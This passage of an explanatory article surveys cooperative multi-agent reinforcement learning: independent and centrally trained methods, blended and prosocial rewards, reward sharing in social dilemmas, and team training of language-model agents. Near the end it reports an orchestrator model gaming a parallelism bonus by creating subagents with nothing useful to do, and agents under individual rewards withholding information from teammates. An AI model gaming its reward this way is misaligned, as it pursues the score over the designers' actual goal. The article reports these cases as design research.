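Both families often use parameter sharing, in which all agents have copies of one neural network trained on everyone's experience. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off. A shared network learns more from the same amount of data but is not specialised for any agent's role. Separate networks allow specialisation, but their number grows with the team and they usually need more training.

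Agents that share parameters can still act differently if their inputs differ. Sunehag and colleagues add a label to each agent's observations to identify its role. In the road game, ten vans running copies of one network on identical inputs could do no better than vans that choose at random. If each copy also receives its van's number, the network can learn to send vans 1 to 5 down the narrow road.

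Sharing parameters can also help with lazy agents, since a skill that one agent learns is immediately available to the others. However, it makes independent and central training harder to distinguish, because each agent may have only a local critic but still use a network trained on every agent's experience.

### Independent PPO on the StarCraft benchmark

By 2020, researchers commonly compared these methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Rashid and colleagues introduced with their longer account of QMIX. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI and sees only a limited area around that unit, but the training algorithm can use the full state. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on 14 scenarios, QMIX had the highest overall win rate, ahead of VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning, which suggested that teams needed a joint value.

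Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They trained IPPO agents on 16 maps with the team reward and local critics. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps. It also beat another group's MAPPO results. When they replaced the local critics with ones that saw the full state, the agents did substantially worse on several hard maps.

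Yu and colleagues then tuned both PPO methods and tested them on 23 maps. IPPO's median win rate matched or beat QMIX's on 21 of them, and MAPPO did about as well as IPPO on most. The table gives median win rates in per cent for four hard maps. The 2020 columns come from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, and the 2021 columns from Yu and colleagues.

| Units against enemies | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
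|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 24 | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6 against 8 | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 8 against 9 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27 against 30 | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

On the first map, MAPPO went from never winning to winning every game, so the early results reflected the implementation as much as the use of central critics. One important implementation detail was the critic's input. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially with many agents, while the general state alone left out local facts such as which actions an agent could take. MAPPO did best when its critic received both the general state and these local facts, without repetition.

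The central critic had a clearer advantage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic could also see the agent's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9, but with five players, IPPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0.

### Results on other benchmarks

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on tasks with no opponents. MAPPO was among the most consistent, and COMA was one of the weakest overall. QMIX and a related method, QPLEX, fell behind actor-critic methods as teams grew. The scores below are average returns, so higher is better:

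| Task | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Opening doors by standing on plates, 4 agents | −211 | −136 |
| The same task, 6 agents | −3,462 | −494 |
| Gathering food, 2 agents on a 12×12 grid | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gathering food, 8 agents on a 25×25 grid | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Keeping a ball in play, 2 agents with image inputs | 200 | 13 |

PPO methods can therefore rival joint-value methods beyond StarCraft too, depending on the task. QMIX was far better in the ball game and slightly better in the smaller food-gathering task. The comparison did not include IPPO, so we cannot tell from these results whether MAPPO needed its central critic.

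*TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, offers a more direct comparison. Both PPO methods did well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. The paper suggests a critic with central information can sometimes generalise poorly or give misleading estimates. QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios, so IPPO's success doesn't mean independent learning works equally well with every algorithm.

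### Why independent PPO did well

IPPO's agents shared parameters in the 2020 experiments, so they benefited from one part of central training. Parameter sharing cannot fully explain IPPO's performance, because a version without PPO's clipping did poorly on all six maps on which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it.

Clipping limits how much each round of training can change a policy. PPO's training objective gives no further gain for changing an action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, there is no further gain from raising a probability of 0.5 above 0.6. Each agent's teammates therefore tend to change more gradually, which may make it easier to learn alongside them. In one study, a lower learning rate did not give the same benefit. Yu and colleagues found that ε values of at least 0.2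 often led to worse policies, as did training too many times on the same data. Both results fit the idea that gradual change helps agents learn together, though neither study tested it directly.

Coordination in the benchmark may also have been easier than it looked. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a StarCraft battle lets agents coordinate through a series of easy steps, so they rarely face a problem like the climbing game. IPPO and many value-decomposition methods failed in a hunting game that penalised agents for acting without their partners.

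In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined what agents learn to do in 37 benchmark scenarios. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with separate parameters, some with memory and some without. Memory significantly improved the return in only 16 scenarios, which suggests that current observations were often enough in the others. Few scenarios tested both hidden information and coordination.

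Memory helped on all twelve StarCraft-style maps in the study, so the maps were not easy in every respect. But agents' simultaneous actions depended on one another, beyond what their current observations explained, on only four of the nine original maps and none of the three revised ones. On eight of the twelve, one agent's past actions and observations helped predict another's later actions, which fits the idea that agents in these battles coordinate in sequence. However, these measurements describe policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and agents trained with a better algorithm might coordinate in other ways.

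### What central training leaves to the designer

Central training changes only one of the four choices in designing a multi-agent system, the signal that updates each agent. The agents still pick their own actions from their own observations. Even if a delivery van was trained with a critic that had data on every other van's cargo, it can't make way for an urgent delivery that doesn't appear in its own observations.

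The designer still chooses whose outcomes count in the reward, although some methods restrict the choice. COMA, VDN and QMIX estimate a single return for the team, so they need a team reward. MADDPG lets each agent have any reward, and it was built for competitive games as well as cooperative ones. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives each traffic signal a critic that takes all the signals' observations as input but learns from that signal's local reward.

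If the ten private cars trained in this way, each rewarded for reducing its own travel time, a car's critic could learn exactly how long each road takes for any choice the others make. The cars would have a more accurate learning signal than independent learners, but they would still crowd the narrow road.

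## Blending an agent's own reward with the rewards of others

The team reward would stop the ten private cars from crowding the narrow road, but it would also commit some owners to losing time for the benefit of strangers. A designer can choose something in between by adding a fraction α of every other agent's reward to the agent's own:

uᵢ = rᵢ + α × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

Setting α to 0 gives the individual reward, and setting it to 1 gives the team reward. At α = 0.5, an agent accepts a loss of one point if the others together gain more than two.

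### How much weight cooperation needs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, count a game as a strict social dilemma only if each agent that cooperates also raises the group's total, whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition. With the blended reward, an agent's payoffs become:

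| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3α | 5α |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + α |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3α > 5, so α must be above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 5α > 1 + α, so α must be above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the partner does, when α is above 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. One then cooperates while the other defects, for a total reward of 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated, and they still have to settle which of them cooperates.

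In the road game, the kth car to enter the narrow road now also counts the minute it adds to the trip of each of the k − 1 cars already there, weighted by α. It gains by entering while k + α(k − 1) is below 10.

| α | Cars on the narrow road | Total minutes | Worst total ÷ 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 or 10 | 91 or 100 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 84 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 6 or 7 | 76 or 79 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 76 | 1.01 |
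| 1 | 5 | 75 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.5, the worst outcome is already within 4 minutes of the best possible total. With weights well above 1, too few cars use the narrow road. At α = 2, only three or four do, and the total can rise to 79 minutes again.

The last column is the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For selfish cars it is 100/75, or 4/3. A theorem in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) implies that 4/3 is also the upper limit for selfish agents in games of this type, where each agent picks a single road and delays grow linearly with traffic. If routes can combine several roads, the limit for linear delays is 5/2, according to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013).

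### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Several standard designs come from experiments done between 2017 and 2020, which used small games and learning algorithms that researchers have since largely replaced. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a designer who controls only one agent can gain by making it care about its partner.

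In a stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or forage. In one version, both get 2 if both hunt, an agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone gets a penalty. If the penalty is −4 and a selfish agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, it hunts only if 2p − 4(1 − p) is at least 1, which means p must be at least 83%. With α = 1, the agent also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, and the threshold falls to 42%. Pairs that start with some doubt about each other are then more likely to hunt together.

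In experiments on this game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. In groups of five, a single prosocial agent greatly improved the odds of a good outcome when it was at the centre of a star, linked to each of the other four, but had little influence when all five were linked to one another. In a game where the lowest effort by any agent determined the project's success, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

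Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested games in which agents had to learn from images. In one, a young plant gave a point to whoever picked it, while a mature one gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial was useful here, because it waited for plants to mature and so gave its partner a chance to discover that waiting earned more points. A single prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. The stag chased the nearest agent, so early in training that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it. The two games have similar incentives, but agents could easily find the good outcome by accident only in the first.

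### Aversion to inequality

A blended reward with α = 1 counts only the total, so it is indifferent between an equal split and one in which a single agent gets everything. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead penalised differences between agents' rewards, using a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

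uᵢ = rᵢ − (a/(n − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (b/(n − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Both sums run over the other agents. The weight a penalises having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and b penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector now gets 5 − 5b, so an agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if b is above 0.4. It still defects against a defector, because cooperating would give it 0 − 5a. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria when b is above 0.4.

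The experiments used two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and they never regrow in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes the fine. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

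Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly removed waste. Envy did not help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the whole group from overharvesting by fining those that took too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires, since fining an agent as it picks an apple can deter it from picking but does not teach it to go and clean. The fines were also so large that they wasted much of what the group had saved.

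The penalty also helped because it gave agents an early warning. A gap between their rewards appears immediately, while the damage from overharvesting appears long after the apples are gone. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how a person likes to divide resources with others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward by describing each division as an angle:

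θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

At an angle of 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets none. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its reward is rᵢ − w|θ* − θ|, where w sets the weight of the penalty for missing the target. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a target of 45° differs from a team reward because the agent meets it whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 100.

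McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In some populations, all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means all agents got the same reward.

| Target angles | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
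| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The purely altruistic populations earned a high total reward, but a few agents received most of it. Even when every agent optimises only the rewards of others, some agents still have to collect the reward, and most agents specialised in serving the few that did.

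McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations produce more capable agents. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the uniform and mixed populations have similar totals. The high scores in the mixed 75° populations may therefore be due as much to the average target as to the variety. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), found that training against such varied partners helped agents deal with unfamiliar ones in some situations.

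Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, also found that fully social agents may concentrate all the reward in one agent, whereas agents that give some weight to their own reward refuse to sacrifice it in this way. They give the example of a fully social car that would wait at a crossroads forever if this lowered the average arrival time. Their method trains one value estimate for the agent's own reward and another for the group's, and blends the two when the agent acts or updates its policy. Because the group estimate is separate, it can be trained with QMIX or COMA, which need a team reward.

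### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

If the agents have different owners, a designer may want to know the smallest change that would bring cooperation about. In the scheme that Willis and colleagues proposed in 2023, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This gives the same preferences as a blended reward with

α = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

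The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma above, α = 2/3 corresponds to s = 60%, so each agent has to give its partner 40% of its reward.

For larger groups, Willis and colleagues studied a version with n agents, in which defecting gives an agent 1 and cooperating gives the others 3 in total. The agents can then keep at most 3/(n + 2) of their rewards, which is 75% for two agents, 25% for ten and about 3% for a hundred. The corresponding weight α is 1/3 for any number of agents. A designer who writes α into the reward function can therefore use the same weight for any group size, but owners who transfer real money have to give away nearly all of it in a large group.

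Transfers can be much smaller if each agent's choice affects only a few others. Suppose the agents sit in a circle and cooperation gives all 3 points to one neighbour. Each agent can keep 75% of its reward, in a circle of any size, if it shares only with the neighbour whose choice affects it. Finding the best pattern of transfers is harder when the game has no such simple structure. Willis and colleagues' program took 86 seconds for 17 agents, and each additional agent roughly tripled the time.

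Sharing rewards is not always enough, because in some games, including the road game, the total is highest when some agents give way and others do not, and equal sharing does not determine which agents should give way. For the five-five split to be the only stable one, the cars would also have to keep less than about 12% of their own gains and losses.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to games too complex to solve on paper. They first trained selfish agents with PPO, adding players one at a time. In a harvesting game, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples in all five runs, but groups of five to seven picked every apple and none grew back. Each agent kept all the apples it picked but bore a smaller share of the future loss as the group grew.

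The selfish agents then continued training while sharing more and more of their reward. In one game with seven agents, the average total reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their own reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Further sharing brought no improvement. The 29% threshold corresponds to an α of 0.4, so these agents didn't need the full team reward to reach the best total. However, the same agents went through every level of sharing in turn, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

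### Helpful acts that nobody sees

A blended reward gives an agent a reason to help, but the agent still has to learn which of its actions helped. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) separates these two problems with the hidden-gifts task. Two agents share a small grid with a single key, and each has its own door. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors open. The agent that finds the key first therefore has to drop it after using it so that the other can open its door. It loses nothing by dropping the key, so this is not a social dilemma. But an agent that picks up the key cannot tell whether the other agent left it there.

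With every algorithm Malenfant and Richards tested, including MAPPO, COMA and QMIX, agents earned the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random. With some methods, agents learned to open their own doors and keep the key. In the 2025 version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards reported that the rate of dropping the key fell to exactly zero with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

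When each agent could also see its own last action, plain policy-gradient learners began to succeed because they could connect the later reward with having dropped the key. The other methods that received this information still failed. PPO's clipping may help on StarCraft, but it did not help here. Malenfant and Richards suggest that clipping may work poorly when the reward changes as the other agent learns.

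They also derived a policy-gradient correction that accounts for this change. The version that uses only the agent's own policy gave the most consistent results, but it requires the designer to know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

### How widely to share reward

A blended reward also includes some of the noise that makes a team reward hard to learn from. If all n agents' rewards vary independently with the same standard deviation, and each agent gives weight α to every other agent's reward, the others' rewards add noise with α√(n − 1) times that standard deviation. With ten agents, this factor is 3 at α = 1 and 1.5 at α = 0.5. With 101 agents, it is 10 at α = 1.

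Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that sharing rewards within a team can both help and hinder learning. Some actions, such as cleaning the water in Cleanup, earn nothing directly but let someone else earn a reward. Having teammates makes an agent more likely to receive some reward when it takes such an action. But as the team grows, an equal share of the team's reward approaches a constant, so the agent eventually gets almost the same reward whatever it does.

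In the simplest test, agents had to visit one place to make a reward available at another. A single agent reached 25% of the best possible reward, and a team of two reached 67%. Teams larger than two were less able to tell good actions from bad ones. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best, with half of the agents cleaning and half picking apples. The two cleaners in a team of four worked on different parts of the river, but two of the three cleaners in a team of six worked on the same part. Teams of two to four also did best in a larger foraging game.

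These results support sharing reward within small teams, but they do not show how widely a large population should share it. In the first two games, everyone was on the same team, so a larger team also meant more agents in the same space. Comparing six agents on one team with the same six in two teams of three would separate the effect of team size from that of the number of agents.

### When altruism backfires

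An altruistic agent can make the group worse off if selfish agents take advantage of what it gives up. Suppose the wide road takes 9.5 minutes, and one of the ten cars can use only the narrow road or a side road that takes 15. If all the cars are selfish, nine of them, including this one, take the narrow road at 9 minutes each, and the total is 81 + 9.5 = 90.5 minutes. If this car is given the team reward instead, it moves to the side road, because it loses 6 minutes but saves the other eight cars on the narrow road a minute each. The car on the wide road then takes its place on the narrow road, and the total rises to 81 + 15 = 96 minutes. The altruist does not return, because that would save it 5 minutes but delay nine cars by a minute each.

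In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) calculated how bad such effects can get in road networks with very many drivers, some fully altruistic and the rest selfish. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it grows as delays rise more steeply with traffic. For any mixture of the two, the worst-case harm from altruism exceeds the price of anarchy for selfish traffic alone.

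Brown's results are worst cases, and many networks perform better. If every agent picks one road from the same set and delays are linear, the 2011 theorem shows that the limit on the price of anarchy falls steadily as the share of altruists rises. The limit is 4/3 with no altruists, 1.2 when half the agents are altruists, and 1 when all are. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for conditions that guarantee an improvement in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. A designer therefore needs to know the network when adding altruistic cars to mixed traffic.

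Even where altruists help the group, they may leave themselves worse off. In the original road game, five cars with the team reward are enough to cut the total to 75 minutes. The five selfish cars take the narrow road every day and arrive in 5 minutes, while the altruists always take 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with α above 2/3 keeps cooperating with a defector and gets nothing, while the defector gets 5.

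Peysakhovich and Lerer accept this objection and recommend prosocial rewards for stag hunts, where both agents prefer the same outcome. For social dilemmas, they suggest strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. Aversion to inequality offers some protection in a two-agent game, because the agent stops cooperating with a defector. In Cleanup, however, Hughes and colleagues found their guilty agents easy to exploit. The objection matters much less if one designer controls every agent, because then there is no selfish partner.

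### Free-riding on shared output

Sharing rewards can also weaken the incentive to work. Bengt Holmström showed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for groups whose members share what they produce but bear the cost of their own effort. Suppose each of ten agents chooses an effort e, which adds e to the team's output and costs the agent e²/2. The group does best when everyone chooses e = 1, for an output of 10, costs of 5 and a net gain of 5. But if the agents split the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what its effort adds, so each chooses e = 0.1 and the group's net gain falls to 0.95.

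Holmström proved that if nobody can observe individual effort, no rule that always divides the whole output among the agents can make the efficient effort an equilibrium. His remedy was to drop the requirement that total pay equal output. For example, an outsider could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 10 and keep all the output if it falls short. An agent that slacked off would lose its whole share.

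This limit applies to money, which the members have to divide, but not to the numbers that a training algorithm uses as rewards. A designer can credit each of the ten agents with the full output. Each agent then receives a full unit of reward per unit of effort and chooses e = 1. Subtracting everyone's effort costs from the output before dividing it also works, since a tenth of the net gain is highest when the net gain is highest. The problem returns if the designer cannot measure those costs, or if the agents represent owners who each bear their own costs.

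### Changing the rules instead of the reward

All the designs so far change what an agent optimises. Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested party may have no reason to adopt such a reward, because the party would give up real gains for a bonus that exists only in its agent's reward function. The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change the consequences of their actions.

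A toll does this in the road game. Suppose the toll for the narrow road is worth 4.5 minutes of an owner's time. With five cars on that road, the trip and toll together are equivalent to 9.5 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes the wide road takes. A sixth car would raise the total to 10.5, so selfish cars settle at the five-five split. If all ten owners share the proceeds equally, each gets back 2.25 minutes' worth. The net burden is then 7.25 minutes each for those on the narrow road and 7.75 for those on the wide road, so all of them do better than in the selfish outcome without a toll, where every trip takes at least 9 minutes. This assumes that the owners all value time equally, and it requires someone with the authority to collect the toll.

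Contracts can work without such an authority if the agents can bind themselves. Agreeing once on a share of future rewards is simpler than promising or paying for particular actions, which requires terms for every situation that could arise. Courts can enforce such agreements between people and companies, and computer programs can enforce some of them automatically. But an agent that expects its partner to give way anyway has nothing to gain by sharing, so it may not want to sign. Agreements that benefit the parties can also harm outsiders, as when firms collude on prices.

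Reciprocity relies only on repeated interaction. Suppose two selfish agents play the prisoner's dilemma and, after each round, meet again with probability γ. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so neither gains by defecting if γ is at least one half. However, if both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and by the same reasoning, no reason to cooperate in any earlier round. Even without a known last round, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium.

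The agents must also be able to see what their partners did. In the hidden-gifts task, an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there, so it has nothing to reciprocate.

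## Training teams of language models on one goal

A firm that owns every agent can give them all the same reward, so it doesn't need tolls or contracts. In 2026, several research groups trained teams of language models this way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. The training algorithm therefore has to determine which tokens from which agents to make more likely after the team succeeds.

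### Comparing whole teams

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training a single model, has the model attempt the same problem several times. The average reward of those attempts serves as the baseline, so the method needs no critic. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, applied it to teams. They run G separate team attempts at each problem and calculate one advantage for each team:

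A_g = (R_g − R̄) / σ,

where R_g is the reward of team g, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token that any member of team g wrote gets the advantage A_g, whether it was part of private reasoning, a message or an answer. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four teams attempt a problem with the s³ reward. A team that fails gets 0, and a team that succeeds gets 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of the text allowance it used. In this example, the four rewards have a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.426.

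| Team | Result | Allowance used | Reward | Advantage for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Any | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | Failure | Any | 0 | −1.00 |
| 3 | Success | 80% | 0.80 | +0.88 |
| 4 | Success | 40% | 0.90 | +1.11 |

If all four teams fail, every advantage is zero and they learn nothing from the problem. If all four succeed, with two using 40% of their allowance and two using 80%, the advantages are +1 for the teams that used less and −1 for the others. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 in reward into a full-strength signal to write less.

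This method does not measure each agent's contribution. An agent that did nothing useful in team 4 still has all its tokens reinforced. But if sharing information early makes success more likely, teams that share early will have a positive advantage more often, so training reinforces early sharing. For habits that are equally common in successful and failed teams, the updates cancel out on average, though this may take many attempts.

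The algorithm trains each agent only on the tokens that agent wrote. Messages from teammates affect what an agent does next, but the agent does not learn to reproduce them. The algorithm also averages over each team's tokens before averaging over teams, so teams that write more tokens do not get more weight.

### Team reward and individual reward in the same experiment

Each s³ team has four copies of a small open model, with no leader or assigned roles. The agents work at the same time, and each decides when to message its teammates and when to read their messages. Agents never see one another's reasoning.

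In the number-pooling task, each of four agents gets a private whole number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Jha and colleagues compared the team reward with an individual reward, which an agent earned only if its own list was correct. They also tested imitation, which trained the model only on what successful teams had written.

In the other task, each agent searches its own copy of the same maze. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and the exit is at one of 27 dead ends. The team succeeds as soon as any agent reaches the exit. The table gives success rates on problems that the agents had not seen in training.

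| Training | Pooling numbers | Searching the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating team before reinforcement learning | 2% | 85% |
| Team reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | – |
| Team reward, no messages | – | 70% |
| Four agents trained alone, best attempt counts | – | 80% |

With the team reward, the agents pooling numbers settled on an efficient routine in which each agent sends its number to everyone once, before reading anything. Few teams did this early in training, but those that did succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that discussed the same problem through direct messages. The team-relative advantage reinforces this kind of difference between teams. Most of the failures remaining at the end of training were copying errors by agents that had received every number.

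With the individual reward, more and more agents waited for their teammates' numbers, and many never sent their own. In about three quarters of the failed teams late in training, at least one agent had sent no messages. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma. All four agents would do better if everyone shared, but an agent's own number helps only its teammates. Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, versus 1.8% for agents that sent messages. A silent member lowered its team's success rate by about 6 percentage points.

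The method of comparison may have made this slightly worse. Under the individual reward, the advantage compared each agent with the average of all 32 agents attempting the same problem, including its teammates. An agent that helped a teammate succeed therefore raised the average it had to beat.

The agents do not seem to have gone silent deliberately. The silent agents' reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they were planning to send their number. Often, a teammate's message arrived while an agent was still composing its first response, and the agent turned to its inbox and never sent its number. Of the agents interrupted this way, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. Training with the individual reward did not discourage this habit. With the team reward, the agents' first thoughts shrank from more than 700 words to about 65, so they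 sent their numbers before anything could interrupt them.

Both groups had also received the same prompt, which told them that they shared a reward. Despite this instruction to cooperate, training with the individual reward made agents stop cooperating.

The sharing routine also worked in larger teams, up to a point. Teams of eight trained with the team reward still led both alternatives by more than 50 points, and teams of twelve led by about 18, but all the methods struggled with sixteen agents. Larger teams need more reliable communication. If each message has a 95% chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly, an agent in a team of four gets all three numbers it needs 86% of the time, but an agent in a team of sixteen gets all fifteen only 46% of the time.

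### What the maze result can show

In the maze, the two rewards produced nearly the same success rate. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent can find the exit without its teammates, but can use their reports to find it sooner and collect its individual reward. This explains why agents read messages, but doesn't fully explain why they send them. The episode ended when the first agent got out, so an agent with an individual reward could lose by sending a helpful report.

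The agents probably kept sharing because they had learned to before reinforcement learning began, by imitating scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and which ones they had finished searching. These demonstrations account for most of the team's ability, since reinforcement learning added only 5 or 6 points with either reward. Without the demonstrations, communicating teams with the team reward reached just 14%, about the same as agents trained alone. No test covered individual rewards without demonstrations. The maze result is therefore evidence that individual rewards can preserve an existing habit of sharing, but it is little evidence about whether they would create one.

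Messages clearly helped in the maze. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, and identical agents tend to try the first one. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door at the first junction, while communicating teams split up and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

The study covers two tasks and models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. A larger model might follow the instruction to share from the start. Each condition had only one training run, so the reported error margins don't include the variation between runs. A second run probably wouldn't reverse the 80-point gap in number pooling, but it could easily reverse the 1-point gap in the maze.

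### Training only the orchestrator

Researchers disagree on which agents in a team to train and what signal to train them on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classified 84 works, some of them older studies or benchmarks. Ten used a shared reward, four used individual rewards and fifteen combined different kinds. Another seven rewarded how well the work was organised by an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and delegates the parts.

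The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains only the orchestrator. Its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) can create subagents, assign each a part of the task and run them in parallel. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their output as part of the environment, like a search result. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. According to Zhang, the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 and 4,000.

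Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is credit assignment, since the correctness of the final answer does not show how well each subagent did its part. The second is stability. If the subagents kept changing, the orchestrator would face the same moving-target problem as an independent learner, whereas freezing them leaves it with an ordinary single-agent problem.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

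r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. With this reward alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, which leaves only r_perf. Permanent bonuses would have rewarded the orchestrator for using subagents even on tasks that one agent could do just as well.

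*Kimi K2.5* also caps the number of critical steps in each attempt, which is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose a task needs 60 steps of work, and the orchestrator spends one step dividing it among three subagents. If they get equal shares, the count is 1 + 20 = 21. If one gets 50 steps and the others 5 each, the count is 51, little better than the 60 a single agent would need. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to divide work evenly, but no reason to add subagents that don't shorten the longest part.

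On tasks that involved searching many sources, the resulting team finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong items, was also higher, at 79.0% compared with 72.8%. This comparison with a single agent does not show how much more the team might have gained if the subagents had learned too. A frozen subagent that writes confusing reports will keep writing them, and the orchestrator can only learn to work around it.

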